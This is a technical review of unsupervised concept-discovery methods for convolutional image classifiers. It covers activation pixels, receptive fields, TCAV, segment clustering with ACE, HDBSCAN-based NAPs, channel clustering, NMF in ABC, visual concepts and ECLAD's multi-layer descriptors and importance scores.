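# Finding concepts inside vision networks by clustering, activation-pixel analysis and matrix decomposition

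## What the methods search: activations, positions and concept vectors

Concept discovery is a branch of research on explaining neural networks. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "police van". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores are mostly right, but the finished weights don't directly show which visual patterns the scores depend on. Researchers can, however, record and search the network's activations, the large grids of intermediate numbers it computes between the photograph and the scores.

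A concept is a pattern that recurs in a network's activations and that a person may recognise in the images that show it, such as an eye, a wheel or a grass texture. Experiments are needed to test whether people do recognise it. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by where the search begins. Supervised methods start with labelled examples of a chosen concept and check whether the network encodes it. Unsupervised methods start with the activations alone and find patterns that recur in them. Some of these patterns may mean nothing to people, and someone still has to inspect and name the results. The unsupervised methods fall into three families: clustering, which groups similar activations; analysis of the activations location by location; and matrix decomposition, which reconstructs the activations from a small set of components.

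### From photograph to activation map

A digital photograph is already a grid of numbers, say 224 × 224 positions with a red, a green and a blue value at each. A convolutional layer turns one such grid into another. It holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. The filter slides across the grid, and at every stop the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, sums the products, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the output of filter k at position (i, j) as

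a(i, j, k) = max(w(k) · x(i, j) + b(k), 0)

where x(i, j) is the patch under the filter, w(k) holds the filter's weights and b(k) is the constant. The outputs of one filter over all positions make up one channel. Since the weights stay the same as the filter slides, a channel measures the same thing in the top left corner as in the middle. All the channels together form the activation map: the output of one layer for one image, a grid of height × width positions with one number per channel at each position.

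In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the grid of positions gets coarser from stage to stage, while the list of numbers at each position, one per channel, gets longer. A 224 × 224 photograph becomes a 56 × 56 map with 256 channels, then 28 × 28 with 512, then 14 × 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 × 7 with 2,048. The network then applies global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed. It averages each channel over all 49 positions, which preserves how strongly the channel responded to the photograph overall but discards where it responded. A single linear layer then turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores.

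Before pooling, one can also read the map by position, taking the values of all channels at one position as a vector of 2,048 numbers, called an activation pixel. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, treat each of these vectors as a description of its own region of the image. This is justified because the network applies the same weights at every position, which makes the vectors comparable. A dog's eye at the upper left of one photograph and another dog's eye in the middle of a second should give similar vectors, and a method can put both in the same table.

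The images that fill the table are called the probing set. A common choice is the training images of a single class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists between 732 and 1,300 training images per class. With 1,300 images and 49 activation pixels per image, the table has 63,700 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 130 million numbers. The same images would fill 254,800 rows of 1,024 columns one stage earlier in ResNet-50.

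### How much of the photograph one position covers

An activation in the first layer depends only on the few image pixels under its filter. In higher layers, each filter covers several activations from the layer below, each of which depends on its own patch, so the area of the image that can influence one position keeps growing. This area is the position's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive its width in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds (filter width − 1) × (the product of the strides of all earlier layers). A layer's stride is the number of positions its filter moves at each step. Three 3 × 3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. With a stride of 2 in the first layer, the width rises to 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11.

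For ResNet-50 they compute a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph. Even the corner position of the 7 × 7 map has a receptive field that extends past the opposite edge. Taken literally, this would mean that each position stands for the whole photograph rather than a region of it.

The idea is still usable because pixels in the field influence the output very unevenly. A pixel near the centre reaches the output along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, for simplified networks, influence falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The width of the effective field, the area that matters, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that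 number. Trained networks do not meet the assumptions behind these proofs, so the paper's measurements are more relevant here. In a network that labels street scenes, with a theoretical field 505 pixels across, the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

An activation pixel therefore represents a blurred disc of the photograph, strongest in the middle and fainter towards the edge. The vector over a dog's eye also reflects some of the surrounding fur and perhaps a little of the lawn behind, so the same eye on a sofa would give a somewhat different vector. Any crop a researcher cuts around the position is an informed guess at what produced the vector. In ResNet-50, neighbouring positions are only 32 image pixels apart, so their discs overlap and the 63,700 rows are far from independent observations.

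### Three choices of row

The methods differ first of all in what one row of the table stands for.

| One row per | How the row arises | Rows from 1,300 images | Location of a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| image or crop | average the activation map over its positions | 1,300, or more with several crops per image | lost within the image or crop |
| image segment | cut the image into patches of similar colour or texture and run each through the network | about 188,500 at 145 segments per image | the outline of the segment |
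| position | take every activation pixel as it stands | 63,700 at the last stage of ResNet-50 | one cell of the 7 × 7 grid |

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, notes that several methods average activations across positions to save memory. But if a pattern appears at only one of 49 positions, averaging reduces it to a forty-ninth of its strength and mixes it with everything else in the photograph. Averaging therefore preserves large textures and whole scenes better than small details such as eyes.

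Segments keep small things separate, but they require a second algorithm to decide where one thing ends and the next begins. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), which introduced the segment-clustering method ACE, acknowledges that the method's results can be no better than its segmentation. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, cuts each image three times by default, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives the figure of 145 segments per image. The tool samples only 50 images per class, which makes about 7,250 rows per class.

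When each position has its own row, the image doesn't need to be segmented, and the patterns found can be mapped directly back onto it. But the cells are coarse and don't follow the outlines of objects, so a wheel may be split across four of them.

### Why a channel is often the wrong unit

Some of the 2,048 channels match things people can name, so inspecting them one at a time would be a simpler alternative to searching. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each channel as a detector. They marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared the marks with human outlines of 1,197 concepts. They measured the overlap by intersection over union, the area that marks and outline share divided by the area that they cover together. Then they applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The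 rotation loses no information and leaves the network's predictions unchanged once the next layer undoes it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80 per cent. This suggests that channels are better aligned with nameable concepts than arbitrary directions are, although the threshold for a match was low, at an overlap above 0.04.

Even if individual channels are special, they can be a poor unit for finding concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that at least some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer has far fewer channels than there are things to tell apart in photographs. For each labelled concept, they trained a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer and compared it with the best single channel. The combination did better on average, by a factor of up to four for some colours. They scored both on separate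 validation images, which matters because a combination can match any single channel on the training images by setting every other weight to zero. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance at outlining a concept peaked with about 16 channels for objects, about 8 for materials and parts, and 128 for colours. Many channels also served several unrelated concepts, so a label such as "the wheel channel" is misleading even when wheels do activate that channel.

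A concept vector is a direction or centre in activation space, with one number per channel. Many papers call it a concept activation vector, or CAV. In a layer with only three channels, the vector (0, 1, 0) corresponds to the middle channel alone, while (0.6, 0, 0.8) combines the first and third. The activation pixel (2, 0, 4) projects onto this second vector with a length of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The pixel (0, 5, 0) projects with a length of zero, whatever the value of its middle channel, because the concept vector is zero there. Repeating this calculation at all 49 positions gives a small map of where in the photograph the concept is strong.

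### Concept vectors from labelled examples

The best-known way to get such a vector needs labels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst gathers photographs of stripes (in some of their experiments, 30 from a search engine) and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole activation map first, so at the last stage of ResNet-50 v would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries and would not belong to any particular position. For each zebra photograph they then compute the directional derivative S = ∇h · v, where h is the zebra score as a function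 of the activations. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Only the sign counts, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives a score of 1. Random photographs also yield a vector, so to screen out meaningless ones they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The method remains in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) offers a quicker way to compute the vectors. The analyst must still think of each concept beforehand and collect the pictures by hand, so a pattern that nobody suspects never gets tested. Unsupervised discovery aims to find such patterns.

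### Finding, showing and scoring

Finding a concept means obtaining a vector, such as a cluster centre or a component of a decomposition. The vector is a list of 2,048 numbers and does not yet have a name.

Showing a concept vector to a person requires further choices. Zhang and colleagues pick the images in which the concept is strongest on average, rescale its map over each image to run from 0 to 1, and highlight the regions above 0.5. With another threshold or set of images, a viewer might give the same vector a different name. Fong and Vedaldi object in particular to showing only the strongest examples, because these tend to be the easy cases and may reveal little about how the vector behaves on ordinary photographs.

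Scoring measures how much the concept affects the network's output. For the last activation map of a network that ends with global average pooling and one linear layer, Zhang and colleagues multiply the concept vector by the class's weights, channel by channel, and add up the products. Suppose that in the three-channel example the weights for "zebra" are (4, 1, −3). The vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) then has an importance of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it could fill every position of every zebra photograph without changing the zebra score. For a class with the weights (1, 0, 2), the same vector has an importance of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The calculation does not include how often the pattern occurs. In earlier layers, the output is no longer a linear function of the activations, so the importance varies from image to image and Zhang and colleagues use an average of derivatives instead.

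Some researchers include importance in the definition of a concept. Lee and colleagues quote a definition under which a concept has to be "important for the model's decision-making process". Clustering and decomposition don't establish importance, since they respond mainly to what is common or large in the activations. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* gives the example of the class "police van". Nearly every photograph of a police van includes some road, so patches of asphalt form a cluster, which the method, ACE, treats as a concept. ACE then uses the TCAV score to test whether the network would give a van parked on a lawn a lower score. If grass appears in only one of the photographs, ACE discards it as an outlier before any scoring, even if it changed the prediction for that van.

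## Clustering image segments and whole-image activations

ACE finds its concepts with k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into k groups, where the user picks k in advance. Each group has a centre, which is a vector of the same length as the data. K-means looks for the centres c that make

J = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

as small as possible. J is the sum, over all data vectors x, of the squared distance to the nearest centre. Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from k provisional centres and alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts each vector in the group of its nearest centre. The update step then moves each centre to the mean of its group. Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when the groups no longer change.

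For example, a layer with two channels might produce four vectors, p = (1, 0), q = (2, 0), r = (0, 4) and s = (0, 6). We run k-means on them with k = 2 and starting centres at p and q.

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Centres | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assign | p, r, s | q | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 54 |
| update | p, r, s | q | (0.33, 3.33) and (2, 0) | 19.3 |
| assign | r, s | p, q | (0.33, 3.33) and (2, 0) | 8.8 |
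| update | r, s | p, q | (0, 5) and (1.5, 0) | 2.5 |

In this example, the poor starting centres did no harm. On real data, different starting centres can lead to different final groups, and the algorithm may not reach the smallest possible J. Outliers also pull strongly on the centres because the distances are squared. And k-means treats a faint and a strong instance of the same pattern as different, because (10, 0) lies far from (1, 0) even though both point in the same direction. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) make a related objection. They want concepts to be linear structures in activation space, which k-means isn't designed to find.

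### ACE step by step

ACE explains one class of one network at a time. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, using 50 training photographs per class as the probing set.

ACE first divides each photograph into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It runs SLIC at three levels of detail, for a total of 145 segments per photograph. The coarsest level is meant to capture whole objects, and the finer levels parts and textures.

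The network accepts only images of a fixed size, but segments vary in size and shape. ACE therefore fills the area around each segment with a uniform grey (a value of 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero) and resizes the result to the input size without preserving its proportions. It then runs each resized segment through the network and records the activations at "mixed_8", a late layer. It measures how alike two segments look by the Euclidean distance between their activations. Earlier layers were better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects, and mixed_8 was the best compromise.

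Next, k-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. Two other algorithms, Affinity Propagation and DBSCAN, don't need a preset number of clusters, but they gave worse results. Affinity Propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which a second round of clustering had to merge.

ACE then keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments per class. It also drops rare clusters. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. These sizes presumably refer to the clusters before trimming, since a cluster trimmed to 40 segments could never meet the second or third condition.

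Finally, ACE scores the surviving clusters with TCAV, using the segments in each cluster as the example images. *FastCAV* replaced TCAV's linear classifier with a faster calculation and concluded that ACE still worked. This change makes scoring faster but doesn't affect the segments or clusters.

### What each step costs

SLIC segments an image using only its pixels, so *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) argues that the segments are not necessarily meaningful to the network. A boundary may cut through something that the network responds to as a whole, such as a face half in shadow, and no later step can rejoin the halves. A better segmentation algorithm solves only part of this problem. HU-MCD, a more recent method, clusters regions outlined by SAM, a large network trained for segmentation. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), HU-MCD finds objects, parts and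 backgrounds, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but does poorly on textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. *ConceptScope* proposes a competing method, so its assessment isn't neutral, but the limitation is plausible because outlining an aeroplane doesn't require distinguishing a military jet from an airliner.

Resizing and padding cause a different problem, because the network was trained on complete photographs and not on stretched patches of fur against a grey background. Its activations for such a patch may differ from those for the same fur on a dog. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* adds that resizing discards scale. This can also be an advantage, since one of ACE's clusters groups two car windows although one is twice as big as the other, as most people would want. But if the network distinguishes a distant car from a close one,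 ACE can't show that.

The procedure also depends on distances in the network matching visual similarity, which may not hold in other networks. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) tried ACE on networks that had not been trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR, a dataset of tiny photographs, unrelated pieces of object and background were clustered together, with almost no consistency in any concept. The paper attributes this to the similarity measure. However, its setup was also less favourable to ACE, since it used only 5 segments per image because smaller segments were often meaningless.

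Discarding segments makes the remaining clusters look tidier but loses information. Some of the 6,250 or more rejected segments per class are junk, but others may show something the network uses. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can't work back from ACE's clusters to the network's prediction, so there is no way to measure how much was lost.

They also object to all-or-nothing membership. If a segment contains a wheel and part of a door, k-means might assign it to the wheel cluster and record nothing about the door. It would also record this segment in the same way as a perfect wheel, because the distance to the centre isn't used again once the segment has passed the cutoff. In matrix factorisation terms, each segment has a coefficient of 1 for one concept and 0 for all the others.

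The number of clusters is also a choice. ACE used 25, while *ConceptExplainer* runs the same procedure on an earlier layer with 10 clusters by default, and lets the user change both settings. K-means merges different patterns if there are too few clusters and splits one pattern into several if there are too many. For one class, ACE returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high TCAV scores. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* leaves open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they belong together. It also reports some clusters that made little sense to people, although none ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) found that outliers and irrelevant background further reduced the number of usable clusters.

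### Clustering whole images without choosing k

Clustering whole images avoids the need for segments and padding. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, record each image's activation map and summarise every channel over its positions, so that images of the same animal can be grouped wherever it stands. They tried four summaries: the maximum, the minimum and maximum, the mean, and the mean with the standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation can separate channels that have the same mean. For example, a channel with a value of 4.9 at one of 49 positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.1, the same as a channel with 0.1 everywhere, but its standard deviation is about 0.7 instead of zero.

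They then divide each channel by its largest absolute value over the probing set, a correction that ACE doesn't make. Without it, a channel that ranges from 0 to 10 would affect the distances far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1, even though the next layer's weights may make the two equally important.

Bäuerle and colleagues clustered the vectors with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. They ruled out k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains. HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a region where vectors lie close together, and it leaves vectors in the emptier space around clusters unassigned. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, needs the user to set how dense a cluster has to be. HDBSCAN works through a range of densities and builds a tree in which large, loose clusters split into smaller, tighter ones. The researchers took the smallest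 clusters in this tree and required at least five images in each.

HDBSCAN removes the need to set k, but the number of clusters it returns still depends on how the activations are summarized and which images are used. In an early layer of Inception-V3, summarizing activations by their maximum grouped product photographs that had an artificial white background with ordinary photographs that had bright areas. Using the mean produced three clusters of white-background images, and using the mean with the standard deviation put most of these images into one cluster. The number of clusters also generally grew with the number of images in the probing set, and Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that different subsets of the data can yield different patterns.

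Whole images also make the clusters harder to interpret. In a late layer of ResNet-50 V2, one cluster consisted of images of people holding fish. The images share a fish, a person, a pair of hands and often a riverbank, and the method doesn't show which of these the layer responds to. Bäuerle and colleagues looked up the training photographs for tench, a freshwater fish, and found that nearly all of them showed someone holding one. This is useful to know about the data, but a person had to discover it, and the clustering doesn't show whether the network needs the hands to recognize a tench.

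### Splitting the meanings of one channel

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) applied clustering to the narrower problem of finding a separate concept vector for each of the unrelated things that one channel may respond to. They studied a late layer of Inception-V3, whose 2,048 channels they call neurons, using a probing set of 130 images from each ImageNet class.

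For a given channel, they take the 100 images that activate it most and average the activations of all 2,048 channels over positions. They then use agglomerative clustering to determine the number of clusters. It starts with each image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the variance within clusters (Ward linkage), stopping when the next merger would exceed a distance threshold of 15. They cluster the same images again using k-means with the resulting number of clusters, remove outliers far from the centres and drop any cluster with fewer than five images. The mean of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector.

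Channel 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and three images with a net-like pattern. The first clustering found these three groups, but the net group was too small to keep, which left one vector for apples and one for sports. Only 52 of the 100 images remained in the end. Other channels responded to both peacocks and vans, or to both toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

The threshold replaces k and matters just as much. For channel 1, which responds to underwater photographs, a threshold between about 14 and 17 separates scuba divers from scenes such as coral, and a higher one merges them. O'Mahony and colleagues present this as a way for the user to choose how fine the concepts should be. That is reasonable for divers and coral, where either grouping makes sense, but it means the method can't determine how many meanings a channel has. Fong and Vedaldi's objection also applies,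 because the method starts from the 100 images that activate the channel most strongly, and such images may reveal little about ordinary ones.

### Clustering the channels of a single image

The methods so far all cluster images or pieces of images. *Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters the channels, one photograph at a time. The last activation map of its network, a version of ResNet-50, has 2,048 channels, each an 8 × 8 grid. The method groups channels that are active in the same places, then adds their grids together and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph to show where the concept is.

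They compare two kinds of input for the clustering. One is the whole grid of 64 numbers per channel, which principal component analysis (PCA) compresses to the few directions in which the channels vary most. The other is only the position of each channel's highest value. They measure a cluster's importance by setting its channels to zero and computing the percentage by which the predicted probability of the class falls. In a photograph of a chain saw, clustering with the whole grid spread the engine over three clusters with a combined importance of 65 per cent, while clustering with the positions put it in one cluster with 69 per cent.

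The design of the second version nearly rules out such duplicates. An 8 × 8 grid has only 64 positions, so the method divides the photograph into zones and groups the channels that peak in each. Two channels that respond to different things in the same zone, such as the colour and the texture of a log, go into the same concept.

Lambert and colleagues also compared four clustering algorithms by their silhouette scores, which compare each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Scores run from −1 (probably in the wrong cluster) to 1 (well separated). With five clusters and whole grids, k-means scored 0.64, two hierarchical algorithms 0.61 and 0.62, and a Gaussian mixture model, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each cluster, −0.03. The small lead of k-means is weak evidence for its concepts, because k-means optimises for compact clusters and the silhouette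 score is higher for compact clusters. A larger limitation is that the method clusters each image separately. It doesn't link the engine in one photograph to the engine in another, so it explains a single prediction and doesn't find patterns that recur across images.

### Activation-Based Concepts

In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues (2026) combine grouping channels within an image with ACE's search across images. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), uses the network's activations to segment images. They tested it on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, with 500 images per class.

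ABC first clusters the channels of each image, leaving out those that are zero everywhere. This step comes from *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, which used agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage and suggested between three and eight clusters. ABC tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best average silhouette score. Averaging the channels in a cluster gives a "cluster map", a single grid that shows where those channels are active.

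Like ACE, ABC then runs SLIC at three resolutions, but on the cluster maps instead of the photograph. It marks the most active 5 per cent of each map and picks the segment that contains as much of the marked area, and as little else, as possible. It crops the original photograph to the smallest rectangle around that segment. This gives three to eight crops per image, compared with 145 segments in ACE. ABC runs the crops through a version of the network that accepts any image size, so they don't need padding or stretching. It then averages the activations over positions to get one vector per crop.

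ABC finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) instead of k-means. NMF rebuilds each vector only by adding parts. ABC runs NMF with each number of concepts from 7 to 20. For each run, it takes the 50 crops with the largest coefficient for each concept and computes the average cosine similarity between their activations (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). It keeps the number of concepts that gives the highest average.

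ABC then drops any concept whose crops have an average similarity below 0.5. For each remaining concept, it computes a new vector by subtracting the mean activation of 500 random images from the mean activation of the concept's 50 crops. It merges concepts whose vectors have a similarity above 0.85. For VGG-16's "volcano" class, these steps removed one hard-to-interpret concept and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. Between 4 and 12 concepts per class remained.

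ABC improves on ACE most clearly in its input. It avoids the grey padding and distorted proportions, and its crops follow the network's activity. A rectangular crop still includes some background, though, and a tight one still lacks the surroundings present in the training images. Bianchi and colleagues also claim that ABC ignores areas that the network doesn't use in its prediction, which is more than the procedure supports. The earlier paper weighted each channel by its effect on the predicted class and removed those with no positive effect. ABC, as described, removes only channels that are zero everywhere, so it can keep a channel that is strongly active over a patch of sky but doesn't affect the score.

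ABC also discards information. It keeps one segment per cluster map, then 50 crops per concept, then only the concepts that pass the filter. A weak or scattered pattern could be lost at any of these stages, and a concept may fail the similarity test because it takes varied forms.

Membership is more flexible than in k-means, because NMF gives every crop a graded coefficient for every concept, so a crop with both a wheel and a door can count towards both. But ABC derives its final concept vectors from the 50 selected crops, weighted equally, and not from the factorisation. These vectors don't reconstruct the activations, so Zhang and colleagues' complaint that nobody can measure the loss applies to them too.

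Instead of presetting k, the user now sets a range and two thresholds. Bianchi and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the results, and they name the lack of a systematic way to set them as a limitation. The merging step directly addresses ACE's three separate ocean clusters, although its threshold of 0.85 is as arbitrary as ACE's 25 clusters. It is also hard to tell how much each change contributes, because the experiments compare the complete method with CRAFT, which applies NMF to square crops taken without regard to the activations. ABC did better when people matched images to concepts, but CRAFT already avoids padding and k-means, so the comparison doesn't test those two changes.

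## Analysing every position: clustering activation pixels

K-means can also cluster activation pixels directly, which gives each concept a location without any segmentation. The network has to process each photograph only once, whereas ACE runs the network on 145 segments.

### Visual concepts

This approach is older than ACE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, asked whether a network trained only to classify objects also represents their parts, and whether it does so with single channels or combinations of channels. They used VGG-16 and photographs of six kinds of vehicle from PASCAL3D+, a dataset with marked points such as wheels and headlights. They cropped each photograph to the vehicle and resized its shorter side to 224 pixels. The clustering uses no part labels, but it benefits from existing bounding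 boxes and category labels for the vehicles.

They concentrated on the pool4 layer, where each activation pixel has 512 channels. For each kind of vehicle, they sampled activation pixels from all the photographs, scaled every vector to length 1 and ran k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out the starting centres. They began with as many clusters as the layer has channels, then merged similar ones. They call the remaining clusters visual concepts, and each kind of vehicle had between 176 (cars) and 257 (motorbikes).

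Scaling the vectors stops k-means from separating faint and strong instances of the same pattern. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − a · b)

so the distance depends only on the angle between them. Wang and colleagues found this step crucial for the clusters, although a similar scaling made little difference when they tested single channels. They suggest that the direction of an activation pixel carries the visual information and its length does not. The drawback is that a very weak response, perhaps to a blank stretch of wall, now counts as much as a strong response to a wheel.

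In a follow-up, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, also tried graded membership. They gave a vector x a share in each concept j of

q(j) = exp(η x · v(j)) / Σₘ exp(η x · v(m))

where v(j) is the concept vector and η sets how strongly the nearest concept dominates. With η = 10 and two concepts whose dot products with x are 0.9 and 0.7, the shares are 88 and 12 per cent. This gave results similar to those of k-means.

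To check whether the clusters match parts of vehicles, the researchers used each one as a detector that fires wherever an activation pixel is close enough to the cluster's centre. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a detector finds every instance of a part before making any mistakes. For each part, they compared the best visual concept with the best single channel. The concepts scored higher on average for all six vehicles, by 0.08 (bicycles) to 0.17 (cars, 0.53 against 0.36). Picking the best candidate raises both scores, but it should help the channels more, because there were 512 channels to pick from and only 176 car concepts. The concepts' higher scores therefore support the argument that single channels are often the wrong unit. A classifier trained on labelled keypoints did better still, scoring 0.58 for cars against 0.45 for the concepts.

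Concepts and parts often did not match one to one. Many concepts responded to two, three or four parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. Several concepts could also respond to different areas of the same part. Other concepts responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains, and a few had no obvious meaning.

The tests also allowed large errors in location. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of the labelled point, which is a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. The 2017 paper was stricter and required a 100 × 100 box around the detection to overlap the labelled box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Two boxes of this size at the same height meet that criterion only if their centres are at most 33 pixels apart. Under this criterion, the average precision of single concepts was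 only 0.31, or 0.16 if the method also had to determine the vehicle's size.

One reason is that concepts often fire slightly to one side of a part's centre. A concept for the top of a wheel, for example, fires above the middle of the wheel. Wang and colleagues used labelled parts to learn these offsets and let 45 concepts vote on the position of each part, which raised the average precision to 0.60, or 0.53 with the size unknown. The concepts together contain a lot of information about location, but extracting it required labels.

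### ECLAD: one descriptor for every image pixel

The best layer for visual concepts depended on the size of the part. Wheels were easier to detect at pool4 (0.92, against 0.83 one stage later), while windscreens were easier to detect at the later stage (0.61, against 0.51 at pool4). *ECLAD* (Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors; Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) combines several layers, so users don't have to choose one. It is designed to find concepts across a whole dataset and then locate them in individual images.

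The method first runs an image x through the network and records the activation maps a₁ to aₙ of n layers. It enlarges each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between positions with weighted averages of the nearest values. Then it joins the enlarged maps along their channels:

d(x) = [U(a₁), U(a₂), …, U(aₙ)]

where U stands for the enlargement. Every image pixel now has its own vector, or descriptor, with one number for each channel of each chosen layer. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) reuses these descriptors in a version for industry.

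Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested five networks and took four layers from each. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, these layers are the outputs of the four stages, which have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. That makes 960 numbers per pixel and about 48 million per 224 × 224 image, or 193 megabytes at 32 bits per number. The same layers in ResNet-50 would give 3,840 channels, 193 million numbers and about 770 megabytes. The four original ResNet-18 maps hold only 376,320 numbers, and enlarging them multiplies this by 128 without adding any information.

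The experiments used up to 200 images per class. With two classes, ResNet-18 produces up to 20 million descriptors, which take up 77 gigabytes, so ECLAD uses minibatch k-means, which needs only part of the data in memory at a time. It takes two images (100,352 descriptors), assigns each descriptor to the nearest cluster centre (the experiments used ten), moves the centres part of the way towards their new members and repeats this with the next two images. Since the images come from all classes, the concepts aren't tied to one class as they are in ACE.

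To locate concept j, ECLAD gives each pixel (a, b) a mask value:

m(j, a, b) = 1 if c(j) is the centre nearest to d(a, b), and 0 otherwise

It displays the concept by dimming the pixels where the mask is 0. The same calculation works on new images without further clustering.

This rule assigns exactly one concept to every pixel. ECLAD assigns even an unusual vector to the nearest centre, however distant, whereas HDBSCAN can leave it unassigned. If a photograph contains an object that was absent from the probing set, one of the ten masks will still cover it.

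### ECLAD's importance score

ECLAD calculates importance from the pixels inside the masks. It computes the gradient of a class score with respect to each activation map, then enlarges and joins the gradients in the same way as the activations. The sensitivity of a pixel is the dot product of the two vectors:

s(a, b) = g(a, b) · d(a, b)

A channel with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes 1 to this sum. ECLAD then averages the sensitivities over all pixels that belong to the concept. It does this separately for images of class k and for all other images, and takes the difference:

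CS(j, k) = mean of s in class k − mean of s in the other classes

This gives a CS of zero to concepts that raise the score equally everywhere. For example, if a concept's mean sensitivity is 0.8 in photographs of defective parts and 0.2 in the others, its CS is 0.6. If background has a mean of 0.5 in both, its CS is zero. For each concept, ECLAD takes the CS with the largest absolute value over all classes and divides it by the largest absolute value for any concept, which gives a relative importance between −1 and 1.

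Unlike the TCAV score, ECLAD's score reflects the size of an effect as well as its sign. Since ECLAD averages over pixels instead of adding them up, a tiny defect can score as high as a background that fills half the image. But the scale is relative, so the top concept always gets 1 or −1, even if the network hardly depends on any of the ten concepts.

The layers probably don't contribute equally to the importance score either. In ResNet-18, the first map has 3,136 positions and the last has 49, but all the information used to compute the class score passes through each map. Sensitivities per position therefore tend to be about 64 times larger in the last map, and enlarging the maps preserves this difference. As a result, the importance score may mainly reflect the deepest layer, even though the clusters depend on all four.

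The score also takes much more computation when there are many classes, because ECLAD needs a gradient for every class in every image. The researchers estimate that ECLAD evaluates the network (1 + number of classes) × (number of images) times, which is 1,200 evaluations for 400 images in two classes, but about 200 million for 1,000 classes with 200 images each. They recommend ECLAD for fewer than about 20 classes and ACE, which can treat each class separately, for around 1,000. ECLAD was faster than ACE in their experiments, which had few classes.

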